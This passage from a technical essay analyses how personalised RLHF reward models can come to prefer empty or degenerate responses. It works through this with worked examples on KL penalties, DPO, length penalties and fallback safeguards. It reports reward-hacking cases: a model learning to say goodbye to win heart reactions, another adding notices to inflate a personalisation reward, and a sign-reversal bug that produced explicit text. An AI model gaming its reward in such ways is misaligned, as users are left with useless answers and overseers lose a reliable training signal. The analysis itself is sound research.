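Here h is any increasing function that turns score differences into probabilities, and f also depends on the prompt. If h is the logistic function, this is still a Bradley-Terry model, and its reward is the negative squared distance. The empty answer in the illustration therefore comes from the linear reward, and developers can avoid it while still using Bradley-Terry.

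However, a reward model that can represent a peak can still put it in the wrong place. Suppose the invented user gets an ideal-point reward of −k(L − a)², where a is the favourite length and k sets how fast the reward falls. The true utility is almost a straight line over the comparison range of 100 to 400 tokens, and a parabola is nearly straight only far from its peak. The least-squares fit to the true utility over that range therefore puts the favourite length at about −3,700 tokens. Zero is the closest possible length, so the empty response gets the highest reward. If developers forbid negative favourite lengths, the fit moves to exactly zero, and the empty response still gets the highest reward.

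PAL guards against this by using other users' data. It learns a small number of prototype points and represents each user as a weighted average of them, with non-negative weights that sum to one. If the prototypes corresponded to favourite lengths of 80 and 250 tokens, nobody's favourite could lie below 80. The invented user would get 80-token answers, which are worth 1.06 to them instead of the maximum of 1.13, a small loss compared with getting an empty response. This protection depends on the prototypes, however. If every training user who likes brevity has seen only long answers, a prototype fitted to their choices can also drift towards zero. PAL also averages the points before the network f maps them, so the mapped average may not lie between the mapped prototypes in the space where the model measures distance.

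The other design, PAL-B, scores a response by its cosine similarity to a direction that represents the user's taste, so every reward is between −1 and 1. An empty response can still get the highest reward, but the bound limits how much higher it can score than other responses.

PAL's experiments cannot show whether ideal points prevent empty answers, because Chen, Chen and colleagues tested PAL on simulated length preferences, created by Li's group, in which the minority's true optimum is length zero. The reported accuracies, 92.8% for workers in the training data and 91.6% for new workers with ten comparisons each, also come from the cosine version. In Lee and colleagues' tests, PAL predicted choices less accurately than a pooled model. An ideal-point reward also misdescribes people who always want more or less of something, such as fewer factual errors, unless their favourite point can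 sit at the edge of what is possible.

### Forbidding negative weights

Another option is to prevent the model from reversing a shared feature. LoRe, one of the reward-feature methods described earlier, does this by restricting each user's weights to a simplex, which means they can't be negative and must add up to one.

For the invented user, the best permitted weight on length is zero. The model would then give all lengths the same score and predict a 50% chance of choosing 100 tokens over 200, when the true figure is 72%. The empty answer would no longer win, but the model would ignore the only preference the user had expressed, which was for concise answers. A simplex also limits the size of the weights, so unanimous choices can't drive any of them to infinity.

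The limit applies only to the weights, not to the shared features, which are learned. If enough training users like brevity, one of those features may reward short answers, and a positive weight on it is enough to make the model favour an empty one. In the data used by Li and colleagues, the workers who preferred brevity supplied 29% of the training comparisons, which is probably enough for such a feature. Forbidding negative weights therefore protects a minority best when it is too small to have a feature of its own, but that is also when the restriction most reduces personalisation for its members.

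Some disagreements cannot be expressed without negative weights. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) builds on LoRe but removes its restriction to non-negative weights, so some users can have negative weights on features that others weight positively. The paper's simulated annotators represent moral views from different centuries. The largest group from the sixteenth century has an average weight of −1.0 on equality and 1.2 on authority, while the largest group from the twenty-first has 1.2 on equality and −0.4 on authority. A single equality feature with non-negative weights could represent one of these groups but not both.

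Freedman's system has a different safeguard. A jury of personalised reward models ranks a set of candidate responses, and a voting rule picks one winner for all users instead of a separate response for each. She suggests that this may make the system harder to exploit, because a response that benefits from a flaw in one juror's reward model still needs support from the others. An empty answer that only one minority juror ranked first would normally lose, but so would the concise answer that this juror wanted, unless other jurors also liked it.

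Some evidence suggests that requiring non-negative weights can make responses worse, although it doesn't isolate the effect of the sign. Shen and colleagues personalise a language model by merging copies of it that each specialise in one reward. They infer the merging weights, which are non-negative and sum to one, from a user's choices. They tested the method on radiology summaries, image captions and stories, with language models simulating the users. The simulated users often preferred responses from a competing method that allowed negative weights. But they also often preferred responses from a simpler method that kept the weights non-negative, and the method with negative weights combined the specialists differently. Allowing negative weights may therefore explain only part of the difference.

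### Keeping quality out of the user's hands

Developers can also let users reweight style while holding the weight on quality constant. The personalised reward becomes

r(y, u) = κ × q(y) + (the user's weights × style features of y)

where q is a shared quality score and κ is a positive number that the developer sets. Barreto and colleagues point out that hand-made features for safety, helpfulness and factuality would be easy to add to their architecture. If the system fitted weights on these features like any others, though, a few unusual choices could make them small or negative. Fixing κ prevents that, and it also prevents the complete reversal in the contrarian example.

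The value of κ doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose q is the share of the needed content an answer covers, 1 − e^(−L/30), the correct κ is 2, and the model fits the invented user's weight on length from their choices. With κ at 1, the highest-scoring answer is about 36 tokens long and is worth 1.04 to the user. With κ at 10, it is about 104 tokens long and is worth 0.90. Both are far better than the empty answer's 0 and not much worse than the best possible 1.13. The highest-scoring length grows with the logarithm of κ, so only a value that is much too low is dangerous, such as 0.3, where the empty answer scores highest again.

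This repair works only if the quality score q is low for an empty answer. A learned helpfulness score is also a pooled reward, and its training data may not have included empty answers, so q can have the same extrapolation problem. Sharing a component between users is not enough either. In the model of Li and colleagues, each user's embedding is a common part plus a personal offset, and they suggest that the common part can capture agreement on topics such as factuality and safety. The personal offsets still led to empty summaries in their simulation. No worker there cared about content, so the common part could not learn a preference for it.

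A fixed κ applies the developer's definition of a helpful answer to every user, so it most disadvantages the few who want a different kind of help.

### Adding empty and very short answers to the comparisons

If an empty response gets the highest reward because nobody compared one with a real answer, developers can ask users to make that comparison. These anchoring comparisons give the model data at the end of the scale where it would otherwise extrapolate.

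The anchors work only if the reward can be nonlinear in length. Suppose that half of the invented user's comparisons are between 100-token and 200-token answers, and the user picks the shorter one 72% of the time. The other half are between an empty answer and a 100-token one, and the user picks the empty answer 28% of the time. A linear reward has a single weight on length, so it has to predict the same percentage for both kinds of pair. The best fit is a weight of zero, which predicts 50% for every pair. This removes the empty answer's advantage, but it also removes the user's preference for shorter answers. If only a tenth of the comparisons are anchors, the model keeps most of that preference but still predicts that the user would choose the empty answer 67% of the time.

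Giving the model a separate feature that marks empty answers fixes the conflict but exposes a new one. The model now penalises zero tokens but still scores everything else linearly, so the highest-scoring answer is one token long, which is worth only 0.06 to the user. Locating the peak requires anchors that cover the whole range from an empty answer to the shortest ordinary one, and a feature that can follow the curve, such as content coverage.

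Anchors also use up scarce feedback, and most people will not enjoy repeatedly confirming that they prefer an answer to an empty response. Their choices will be nearly unanimous, so they are poor evidence of the size of a reward gap. This matters less for an anchor, since its main purpose is to establish which response is better.

Developers could save users the effort by writing the labels themselves, assuming that everyone prefers a real answer to an empty one. In a personalised model, these labels must train each user's own weights. If they train only the shared features, a new user's choices can still produce a negative weight that overrides the labels' effect. The assumption is also occasionally false. If a user says they are about to paste a long document and asks for no reply until then, the shortest possible response is the right one.

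### Asking whether an answer is good enough

Comparisons don't show whether either response was acceptable, so developers can also collect ratings of single responses or let users say that neither is acceptable. They can treat "neither" as a third choice with its own reward t. The model then learns scores relative to t, and a system can decline to send any response that scores below t.

Setting a zero point doesn't correct the slope. Suppose the invented user rates answers of 100 to 400 tokens and accepts one with probability σ(U − 0.5). The model can learn the acceptance threshold from these ratings, and a reward of 2 − 0.01L fits them well. But that reward gives the empty answer a score of 2, so the model predicts an 82% chance that the user would accept it, when the true chance is 38%. The empty answer would therefore clear a rejection threshold more easily than any answer the user had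 rated.

Ratings do help if some of the rated responses are very short, and a single rating of an empty answer is more informative than a comparison between two long ones. A scale with a maximum can also help. If a user gives a 100-token answer 95 points out of 100, a better answer can gain at most 5 points, so a model that predicts a large gain from further shortening must be wrong. But people use scales differently. Some rarely give more than 70 points and others rarely give less, and the model has to estimate these habits from the same short history.

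Asking how much better one response is than another provides less protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses this information to add a margin to a pooled reward model, which is the amount by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the other's. The margin is estimated from ten simulated judgments per pair, and is 1 if they are unanimous and 0 if they split evenly. On 25 pairs from PRISM, the correlation between the model's predictions and annotators' estimates of how many people would prefer each response rose from 0.47 to 0.66. But a margin still describes only the difference between two responses. If a user says that a 100-token response is much better than a 400-token one, a linear model's slope becomes steeper and the empty response scores even higher.

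## When an optimised model would actually produce the degenerate output

A reward model can give an empty answer its highest score without any user receiving one. Whether users receive one also depends on how often the reference policy would write that answer and how strongly training or sampling favours high rewards.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an exact solution. It appears in an early OpenAI paper by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and Li and colleagues restate it for any reward model:

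π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π_ref(y) is the response's probability under the reference policy, π(y) is its probability under the best possible policy, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities sum to one. Any other policy has a lower average reward after the penalty, by β times its KL divergence from this solution. For two responses a and b, Z cancels:

π(a)/π(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

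Suppose the reference policy returns an empty answer one time in a million and a normal answer otherwise, and the reward model scores the empty answer 1 point higher.

| β | Factor by which training multiplies the odds of an empty answer | Share of empty answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.08 | 268,000 | 21% |
| 0.07 | 1.6 million | 62% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

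The two kinds of answer are equally likely when β equals the reward gap divided by the logarithm of the odds against an empty answer under the reference policy. Here, that β is 1/13.8, or about 0.072. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 makes empty answers nearly certain instead of occasional. If empty answers were a thousand times rarer in the reference policy, the β at which the two are equally likely would fall only to 0.048.

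### Reward scale

Only the ratio r/β appears in the solution, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. For users who always choose the same way, the size of the fitted weights depends largely on the developer's settings. In the earlier example of 30 unanimous choices, the weight was −1.9, −3.7 or −5.6 per 100 words, depending on the strength of the ridge penalty. If the normal answer has 100 words, the crossover β is 0.14, 0.27 or 0.41 respectively. A developer who loosens the ridge penalty and leaves β alone could cause empty answers even if the user's choices stay the same.

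Published values of β fall on both sides of 0.072, the crossover for a reward gap of 1. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled rewards to have a variance of 1 on the reference policy's samples, then used a β of 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit summaries. If an empty answer scored one standard deviation above a normal one, and nothing else penalised it, a β of 0.1 would give 2% empty answers and a β of 0.03 would give almost only empty answers. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) used a β of 0.05 and clipped the rescaled rewards at 0.8. Clipping limits how far an empty answer can outscore a normal one, but may not prevent degenerate output. If a normal answer scored the average of 0 and an empty one scored the limit of 0.8, the best policy would still return the empty answer 90% of the time.

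Rescaling rewards over all users together doesn't protect a minority user whose own weights are unusually large. Developers would have to rescale each user's rewards separately.

Some developers fix the KL divergence and let β vary. Ziegler and colleagues did this for two text-continuation tasks, with targets of 6 and 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). If the empty answer has a reference probability of one in a million, a policy that always returns it has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, which exceeds both targets. But a policy could return it 48% of the time and stay within 6 nats, or 76% of the time and stay within 10.

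### Better answers on the way to an empty one

Real language models can produce responses of many lengths, some of which may suit the user. Take the invented user from the previous section, whose favourite length is 57 tokens and whose fitted reward falls by 1 point per 100 tokens. Suppose the reference policy writes 200 tokens 99% of the time, 57 tokens 1% of the time, and an empty response once in a million times.

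| β | Empty | 57 tokens | 200 tokens | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.01% | 4% | 96% | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 93% | 7% | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 97% | under 0.01% | 1.10 |
| 0.05 | 90% | 10% | under 0.01% | 0.11 |

Lowering β to 0.1 helps this user a great deal, because the reward model correctly scores a 57-token output above a 200-token one. Lowering β further ruins the output. The learned reward keeps rising even then, so developers who monitor only that reward would see what looks like steady progress.

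Short, fluent failures are a greater danger than empty answers because the reference policy generates them more often. Suppose the first example also included a one-line reply that ignores the question, with a reference probability of one in a thousand and a reward 0.1 below the empty answer's. At a β of 0.1, the best policy would return this reply 89% of the time and the empty answer 0.2% of the time, so a test that counts only empty outputs would miss most of the failures.

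### Training may stop short of the optimum

The formula describes the result of perfect training, but real training learns from samples. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million. A reference policy that returns an empty answer once in a million times would produce about two empty answers in 2 million samples, so their reward might hardly ever be used in training. On a task where Ziegler's team could estimate the optimum, the trained model was still well short of it after 2 million samples, although longer training closed most of the gap.

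This gives some protection, for the same reason that Kim and Choi's simulated robots never learned to run fast. But training can reach empty answers gradually. If it first makes 57-token answers common, then 20-token answers, the model becomes more likely to stop early, and so more likely to sample an empty answer. The remaining protection depends on the number of samples and on how gradually the reward rises as answers shorten to zero tokens.

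### Best-of-n is much safer and weaker

Best-of-n can only return what the reference policy happens to sample. With n = 40, the largest number in Barreto and colleagues' tests, the chance of sampling at least one empty answer is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^40 ≈ 0.00004

or about 4 in 100,000. Best-of-n can raise the probability of any response by a factor of at most n, here 40, whereas reinforcement learning at a β of 0.05 raises the odds by a factor of 485 million. To return the empty answer half the time, best-of-n would need about 693,000 samples per question.

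Reward scale has no effect on best-of-n, since an empty answer in the sample is selected whether it leads by 0.01 or 100. An inflated weight from unanimous choices therefore does no extra harm. But this user is protected from empty answers only because the reference policy rarely produces them. If a software fault made 1% of its outputs empty, best-of-40 would return an empty answer to this user 33% of the time.

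Best-of-40 sampling is safer, but it gives the user less benefit than reinforcement learning. The reference policy in the table above produces a 57-token answer 1% of the time, so best-of-40 finds one for only 33% of questions. The user's average utility is 0.37, compared with 1.10 from reinforcement learning at a β of 0.1. Generating 40 answers to return one also takes far more computation than generating a single answer.

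### How direct preference optimisation reaches unseen responses

DPO comes from the same KL-penalised objective, but its loss includes only the responses in the training pairs:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

This loss falls when the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a probability of 40%, the rejected one 40% and everything else 20%. One trained model gives them 79.2%, 0.8% and 20%, and another gives them 19.8%, 0.2% and 80%. The chosen response is 99 times as likely as the rejected one in both models, so both have the same loss, even though the second has moved most of the probability to responses that nobody compared.

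Which of those responses gain depends on how the network generalises from the pairs, because the loss doesn't determine it. A language model ends its answer by producing an end marker. If the chosen response is always the shorter one, making the end marker more likely at every point lowers the loss. At the start of an answer, the same change produces an empty response. This explanation follows from the form of the loss, and it fits the empty summaries in Li and colleagues' experiment.

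DPO's implicit reward can also mislead about what the model will write, because it measures how far a response's probability has moved from the reference policy. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) found that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. High implicit-reward accuracy, such as the 94% in Li and colleagues' experiment, is therefore compatible with very different outputs.

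### Why log-probabilities favour short text

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so each extra token makes it smaller. If every token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. An empty answer with a probability of one in a million is about 4,900 times more likely than that particular answer. The model still almost never returns the empty answer, because the vast number of normal answers together have nearly all the probability.

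This matters for preference methods that drop the reference policy and use the log-probability itself as the reward. Summed over tokens, that reward starts out higher for short text, but training on it can make the model's outputs longer. Meng and colleagues explain that when the chosen response is the longer one, training has to inflate the probability of long sequences to overcome their lower starting reward, and the model ends up writing longer, lower-quality text. For a user who always chooses the shorter response, the starting reward would already favour the chosen response, so the loss would start low and training would change the model little.

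SimPO therefore divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) argues that this creates another shortcut. It found, for two base models, that the average uncertainty per token falls as responses get longer, so shorter responses tend to have worse average scores. A model can then lower the score of a rejected response by learning to end such responses early instead of learning what is wrong with them. Since the recorded responses have fixed lengths, the model can only use this shortcut through what it learns about when to stop.

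Gupta and colleagues counter it by penalising the probability of the end marker in proportion to how far the response falls short of a target length. Their target is the longest response to the same prompt. That would work against the preference of a user who likes brevity, so a personalised system would need a lower target for that user.

### Translation models whose best output is nothing

The clearest evidence that a model can score an empty output highest comes from machine translation. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built a search method that always finds a translation model's most probable output. When they used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German, the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of them. With a larger and better model, the figure was 25.8%. Empty translations were most common for long sentences.

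Nobody had noticed because ordinary translation systems use a limited search. The standard method, which keeps the ten best partial translations at each step, missed the most probable output for 57.7% of sentences and never returned an empty translation. Its translations scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the exact search scored 2.1. Best-of-n could similarly hide a flaw in a reward model until a developer switches to stronger optimisation.

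These models had no reward model, and the failure came from adding up log-probabilities. Chatbots usually avoid this failure because they sample their answers instead of searching for the most probable one. Later work on SimPO and REFA shows that the same summing still causes problems when log-probabilities serve as rewards.

### A reward with its sign reversed

Ziegler and colleagues reported an accident from the same year, in which a code change reversed the sign of the reward during a run meant to produce text with positive sentiment. Reversing the reward would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the two changes together still kept the model close to natural language. The human raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that kind of text, whatever the starting passage.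 The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after training had finished.

Much the same would happen to the user whose fitted reward is the majority's reward multiplied by a negative number. The accident suggests that, with a working KL penalty, such a user would get an empty answer less often than fluent text that most people dislike. Without a KL penalty, Ziegler and colleagues' model produced strings of repeated words that scored well on positive sentiment.

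### Length penalties in reasoning models

Recent work on reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, is a closer parallel because developers deliberately reward brevity. *HAPO*, by Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025), adds a length reward to a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, for a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

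| Weight on the length reward | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2,066 | 83.65% |
| 0 | 1,381 | 84.40% |
| 0.1 | 473 | 74.94% |
| 0.5 | 370 | 74.54% |
| 1 | 661 | 79.08% |

With a weight of 0.5, GSM8K answers became 82% shorter and accuracy fell by 9 points, so some answers had probably become too short to be right. On MATH500, a harder set, the same model's answers became only 37% shorter and accuracy held steady. The middle weights shortened GSM8K answers more than the full weight did, which Huang and colleagues did not expect. They suspect the cause is how their training algorithm rescales rewards within each batch.

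That rescaling can also reinforce wrong answers. The algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives −1 to responses that exceed the length limit, 0 to wrong ones and 1 to correct ones. In a group of six overlong responses and two short wrong ones, the average is −0.75, so ordinary GRPO reinforces the two wrong answers. A length penalty can also push a correct but long answer below the average. The paper's method prevents both problems by never letting a wrong answer count as above average or a correct one as below average.

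*The Policy Cliff* (2025) shows theoretically that when several responses are equally correct, even a small length penalty makes only the most concise one optimal. This is harmless if correctness excludes empty answers. But if a personalised reward puts almost no weight on content, an empty answer ties with a full one on everything except length, so any length penalty favours the empty one.

### What has happened in personalised systems

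Li and colleagues' simulation appears to be the only published case of a personalised model returning empty answers because of a learned preference. It used neither the choices of real users nor a separately trained personalised reward model. Empty answers for real minority users are therefore a prediction from the theory and from related failures.

The closest experiment on personalisation produced a different failure. In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained on a Bradley-Terry reward learned to add a short notice after its answers and to mention the user's traits explicitly. Both raised the reward without making the answers much more personal. A personalised reward can thus make responses longer as well as shorter, depending on which superficial features score highly.

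A pooled model trained on real reactions came closer to stopping early. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained on a prediction of whether users would react to a message with a heart. People often send hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The share of messages with "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2% under moderate optimisation and 2.8% under stronger, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. In some conversations it said goodbye every turn. Its messages still had content, but it had learned to end conversations that users had not finished.

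### A stronger KL penalty for some users

Developers can choose β to keep the failure below a target rate. If the reference policy returns the empty answer with probability p and its reward lead is Δ, the rate stays below a small target t when β is at least about

Δ / ln(t/p)

If a degenerate output has a lead of 1 and a reference probability of one in a million, β must be at least 0.22 to keep its probability to one in 10,000. A β this high also weakens useful personalisation. When a good short answer scores half a point above the usual one, optimisation raises its odds relative to the usual answer about 10-fold, compared with about 150-fold at a β of 0.1. Minority users lose most if the reference policy already writes what the majority likes.

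Using a larger β for users who have made few choices, and whom the model therefore knows less about, helps against random errors but can leave users with more choices exposed to empty answers. With the strongest ridge penalty in the earlier example, five unanimous choices gave a weight of −0.8 per 100 words and thirty gave −1.9. Suppose a developer sets β at 0.2 for the user with five choices and 0.1 for the user with thirty, and the normal answer has 100 words. The first user gets an empty answer about 5 times in 100,000, and the second gets one 99% of the time. The second user has made more choices, but none of them involved a very short answer. A better rule would raise β when the model starts writing answers outside the range the user has compared.

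Adjusting the KL penalty alone may not be enough. In 2023, *A Long Way to Go* tested many remedies, including changes to the KL term, for the opposite problem, in which models write ever longer answers. No remedy worked in every setting.

### Minimum-content checks

Developers can penalise responses that are too short. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without a line break between its 55th and 75th tokens, so an empty summary would also have scored −1. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) uses a gradual penalty to stop AI agents from avoiding privacy leaks by writing almost nothing. The penalty starts when a response falls below half the average word count of two reference responses, and it grows in proportion to the shortfall, up to 4 points for a nearly empty response.

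If the references average 200 words, the floor is 100 words, and each word below it subtracts 0.04 points. For a user with a fitted weight of −3.7 per 100 words, cutting an answer from 100 words to nothing adds 3.7 points and subtracts 4, so the 100-word answer still scores higher. With a weight of −5.6, the same cut adds more than it subtracts, and the empty answer scores highest again. To prevent this, the penalty has to grow with the size of the user's weight, or the system has to reject short answers outright.

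A floor also doesn't remove the reward for shortness. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many outputs clustered just above that minimum. A personalised model's answers could cluster above a floor in the same way. A floor of 100 tokens would also rule out the 57-token answers that the invented user likes best.

Checking a response for completeness is less crude than checking its length. *COPE* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model to score a response 1 if it covers the key points of the task and 0 if it doesn't. It multiplies this by a personalisation score based on the user's ratings, so a response that fails the task gets a reward of 0 however well it suits the user. It also keeps a KL penalty. In a test with 256 simulated users, the combined score on new tasks rose from 2.36 out of 10 before training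 to between 4.58 and 4.74, depending on how often users gave feedback.

Multiplication works here because ratings are never negative. Bradley-Terry rewards have no fixed zero, so multiplying them in the same way could reward incomplete answers. If the invented user's reward for a 100-token answer is −1, a complete answer scores −1 and an incomplete one scores 0, so training would favour the incomplete answer. Developers would have to make all rewards positive before multiplying, or instead subtract a large fixed amount from incomplete responses.

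### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

HAPO gives a length bonus only to correct answers that are shorter than the shortest correct answer found so far for the same problem. Wrong answers shorter than that record get 0, and all answers longer than it lose points. A cap on this penalty keeps every correct answer's score above every wrong one's. At full weight, HAPO made answers 33% to 59% shorter on average for three small models, while accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points.

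The guarantee applies to single answers, but training maximises the average reward. Suppose the record is 500 tokens. A model that always answers correctly in 500 tokens averages 1 point. A correct answer of 250 tokens earns about 1.71 points, so a model that writes 250 tokens and is right only 60% of the time has a higher average, about 1.02.

On difficult problems, an empty answer can also get a higher average reward than a real attempt. If the record is 500 tokens and the model's 1,000-token attempts succeed 20% of the time, each success gets a reward of 0.3 and each failure gets −1. The attempts then average −0.74, while an empty answer gets 0. The formula used by Huang and colleagues allows this collapse, although they don't report it happening.

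Tan and colleagues also apply the length reward only to correct answers. Their larger model's answers became 39% shorter on average, while accuracy rose from 69.3% to 71.1%. They trained without a KL penalty, so rewarding brevity does not always damage answers, even when the model isn't penalised for moving away from the reference policy.

Both methods depend on maths problems having answers that a program or another model can check. A personalised assistant would need a judge to decide whether an open-ended answer is good enough, and a learned judge has the same extrapolation problem as the shared quality score in the previous section.

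### Falling back to the pooled model

When a response fails a check, the system can discard it and send one from a language model trained on the pooled reward. A user who likes brevity then gets an answer that is too long, which is usually better than no answer. Because the check runs after generation, it also catches failures that the model learned in training.

How much a user loses depends on how often the fallback operates. If 2% of a user's responses fail, the user still gets personalised answers the rest of the time, but at 99.8% the user effectively has the pooled model, and the personalised one only adds overhead. Developers should therefore record the fallback rate separately for each user.

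Blending the pooled and personal rewards gives a softer fallback, but it can cancel the preference it is meant to moderate. If the majority's reward rises by 1 point per 100 tokens and the user's falls by 1, length has no effect on an equal blend. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* used a similar blend of predicted heart reactions and other rewards. For future work, it suggests optimising for hearts only among responses with a high helpfulness score. Applied to personalisation, that rule would use the user's tastes to choose among acceptable answers without letting them outweigh the requirement to answer the question.

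## How to decide whether such a failure is acceptable in deployment

Safeguards make degenerate answers rarer but seldom eliminate them, so developers must decide what failure rate they can accept, and for which users. This decision depends partly on why the model gives a user an extreme answer.

### Three explanations for an empty answer

A user may get an empty answer because they really want almost no text, because the model extended an ordinary taste for brevity too far, or because their choices were noise, such as careless clicks. The recorded choices can look the same in all three cases.

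When a user's history is short, an apparent preference may well be noise. Suppose that 2% of users always pick the shorter answer and the other 98% pick at random. Among users who have picked the shorter answer five times out of five, only 40% actually prefer brevity. After ten out of ten, the share is 95%. Developers can detect a user who always clicks on the left by repeating an old comparison with the two answers swapped. Some users will change their choice for other reasons, though. Dong and colleagues, who note that survey researchers aim for a reliability score between 0.7 and 0.9, doubt that people's choices between responses are more consistent than that. Consistency falls further when people have no strong view or when the two responses hardly differ.

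An anchoring comparison, in which a user who likes brevity chooses between an empty answer and a short useful one, can show whether that user would prefer no answer at all. The table shows the expected choices of the invented user whose favourite length is 57 tokens, a user whose reward really keeps rising as answers get shorter, and a user who clicks at random.

| User | Picks 100 tokens over 200 | Picks an empty answer over 57 tokens |
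|---|---|---|
| Wants as little text as possible | 73% | 64% |
| Likes brevity up to a point | 72% | 24% |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% |

Developers need both columns because a random clicker picks the empty answer at a rate between those of the other two users. Even with both columns, each user has to make about ten choices that include an empty answer. If developers classify users as wanting almost nothing when they pick the empty answer at least five times out of ten, they misclassify 7% of users who like brevity up to a point and miss 11% of those who really want almost nothing. Asking many users with similar histories once or twice each is less tiresome, but the result then describes the group. For example, if the group picks the empty answer 40% of the time, about four in ten of its members may want almost nothing.

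Developers can also ask users to describe what they want in writing. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed the instructions that 1,500 PRISM participants wrote for an imagined AI model. Participants often separated what the model should do by default from what it should do on request. For example, someone may want one-line answers only when they ask for them. Pairwise choices can't record this distinction. Written instructions still need interpretation, and two people who independently coded the values in a sample of them reached a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

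### A case on which the standards disagree

In this invented example, 2 users in 100 like brevity. They value a useful answer of the right length at 1, a useful answer that is too long at 0.6, and an empty answer at 0. The personalised model gives them a useful answer of the right length half the time and an empty one the other half. A developer could add a check that replaces each empty answer with the pooled model's answer. The check occasionally rejects a good answer, which makes the results slightly worse for the other 98 users.

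| Design | Value to each majority user | Value to each minority user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.796 |
| Personalised, no check | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.892 |
| Personalised, with fallback | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.888 |

### Respect for expressed preference

By this standard, developers should give people what they choose, even if the result looks odd to others. Minority users benefit most, because any other definition of a good answer will probably reflect the majority's taste. If a user has repeatedly picked an empty answer over a short useful one, or has asked the model not to reply yet, an empty answer is correct.

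Most users who would get empty answers have never expressed a preference for them. They chose between answers of 100 tokens or more, and the reward model extrapolated from those choices to shorter answers. Respect for users' choices justifies giving them the shortest answer they have picked, or one slightly shorter, but not a kind of answer they have never seen. This standard also gives no guidance on new users, who have expressed almost no preferences.

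### Average benefit

Averaging counts every user equally and lets a large gain for many outweigh a loss for a few. Its defenders can point out that every change to a widely used system makes someone worse off, so a developer who refused to make anyone worse off would never improve anything. In the example, the average favours the personalised model without a check, although half of the minority's answers are empty. The fallback adds 0.3 for each of two users, so it raises the average only if it lowers the score for each majority user by less than about 0.006.

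Some welfare measures give more weight to people who are badly off. Halpern and colleagues describe one, Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. If one response is worth 2 to everyone and another is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest, the averages are equal but Nash welfare is higher for the first. In the example above, though, the minority is only 2% of users, so the geometric mean, which ranks designs in the same order as the product, is still slightly higher without the check (0.889 to 0.888).

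As the Pell Grant example showed, developers also can't calculate an average benefit from pairwise choices. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Gölz and others that bounds the resulting loss. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and a person chooses y over y' with probability σ(η(r(y) − r(y'))), so a larger η means more predictable choices. The theorem compares the best achievable average reward with the average from Bradley-Terry training without a KL penalty. In the worst case, the ratio between them grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². With one comparison per person, the worst-case ratio for any method grows at least in proportion to η. Collecting more information from each person helps. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the distribution of preference types, and response times may indicate how strongly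 people feel.

### Protecting the worst-served user

Chakraborty and colleagues' *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) trains a separate reward model for each group of users, then looks for the single language model that does best for whichever group it serves worst:

maximise over π the smallest, across groups u, of [average r_u − β × KL(π, π_ref)]

Under this rule, a failure counts even if the group it affects is small. In one experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted concise ones, and the trained model wrote text that was both positive and concise. The fallback is the best design in the table under this rule, because its worst-served users get 0.80.

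The main objection is that the method needs an accurate reward for the worst-served group, which is often the group with the least data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of 1% to 20%. The minority's scores fell as its share of the data shrank, and came close to the majority's only at about 20%. The paper's own method learns shared features from everyone's data, and raised the win rate against MaxMin-RLHF's answers by up to 20%. But a group's weights on those features still have to be learned from its own choices. Like LoRe's weights, they can't be negative, so they can't reverse a shared preference for longer answers.

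If the minority's learned reward is highest for an empty answer, trying to protect the minority by raising that reward will produce more empty answers. Comparing groups also requires a common scale. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that choices determine each group's reward only up to a constant, and they rely on a linear reward model to make the comparison meaningful. Developers can avoid both problems by identifying the worst-served users from measured outcomes, such as completed tasks or direct ratings, instead of learned rewards.

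### No group made worse off

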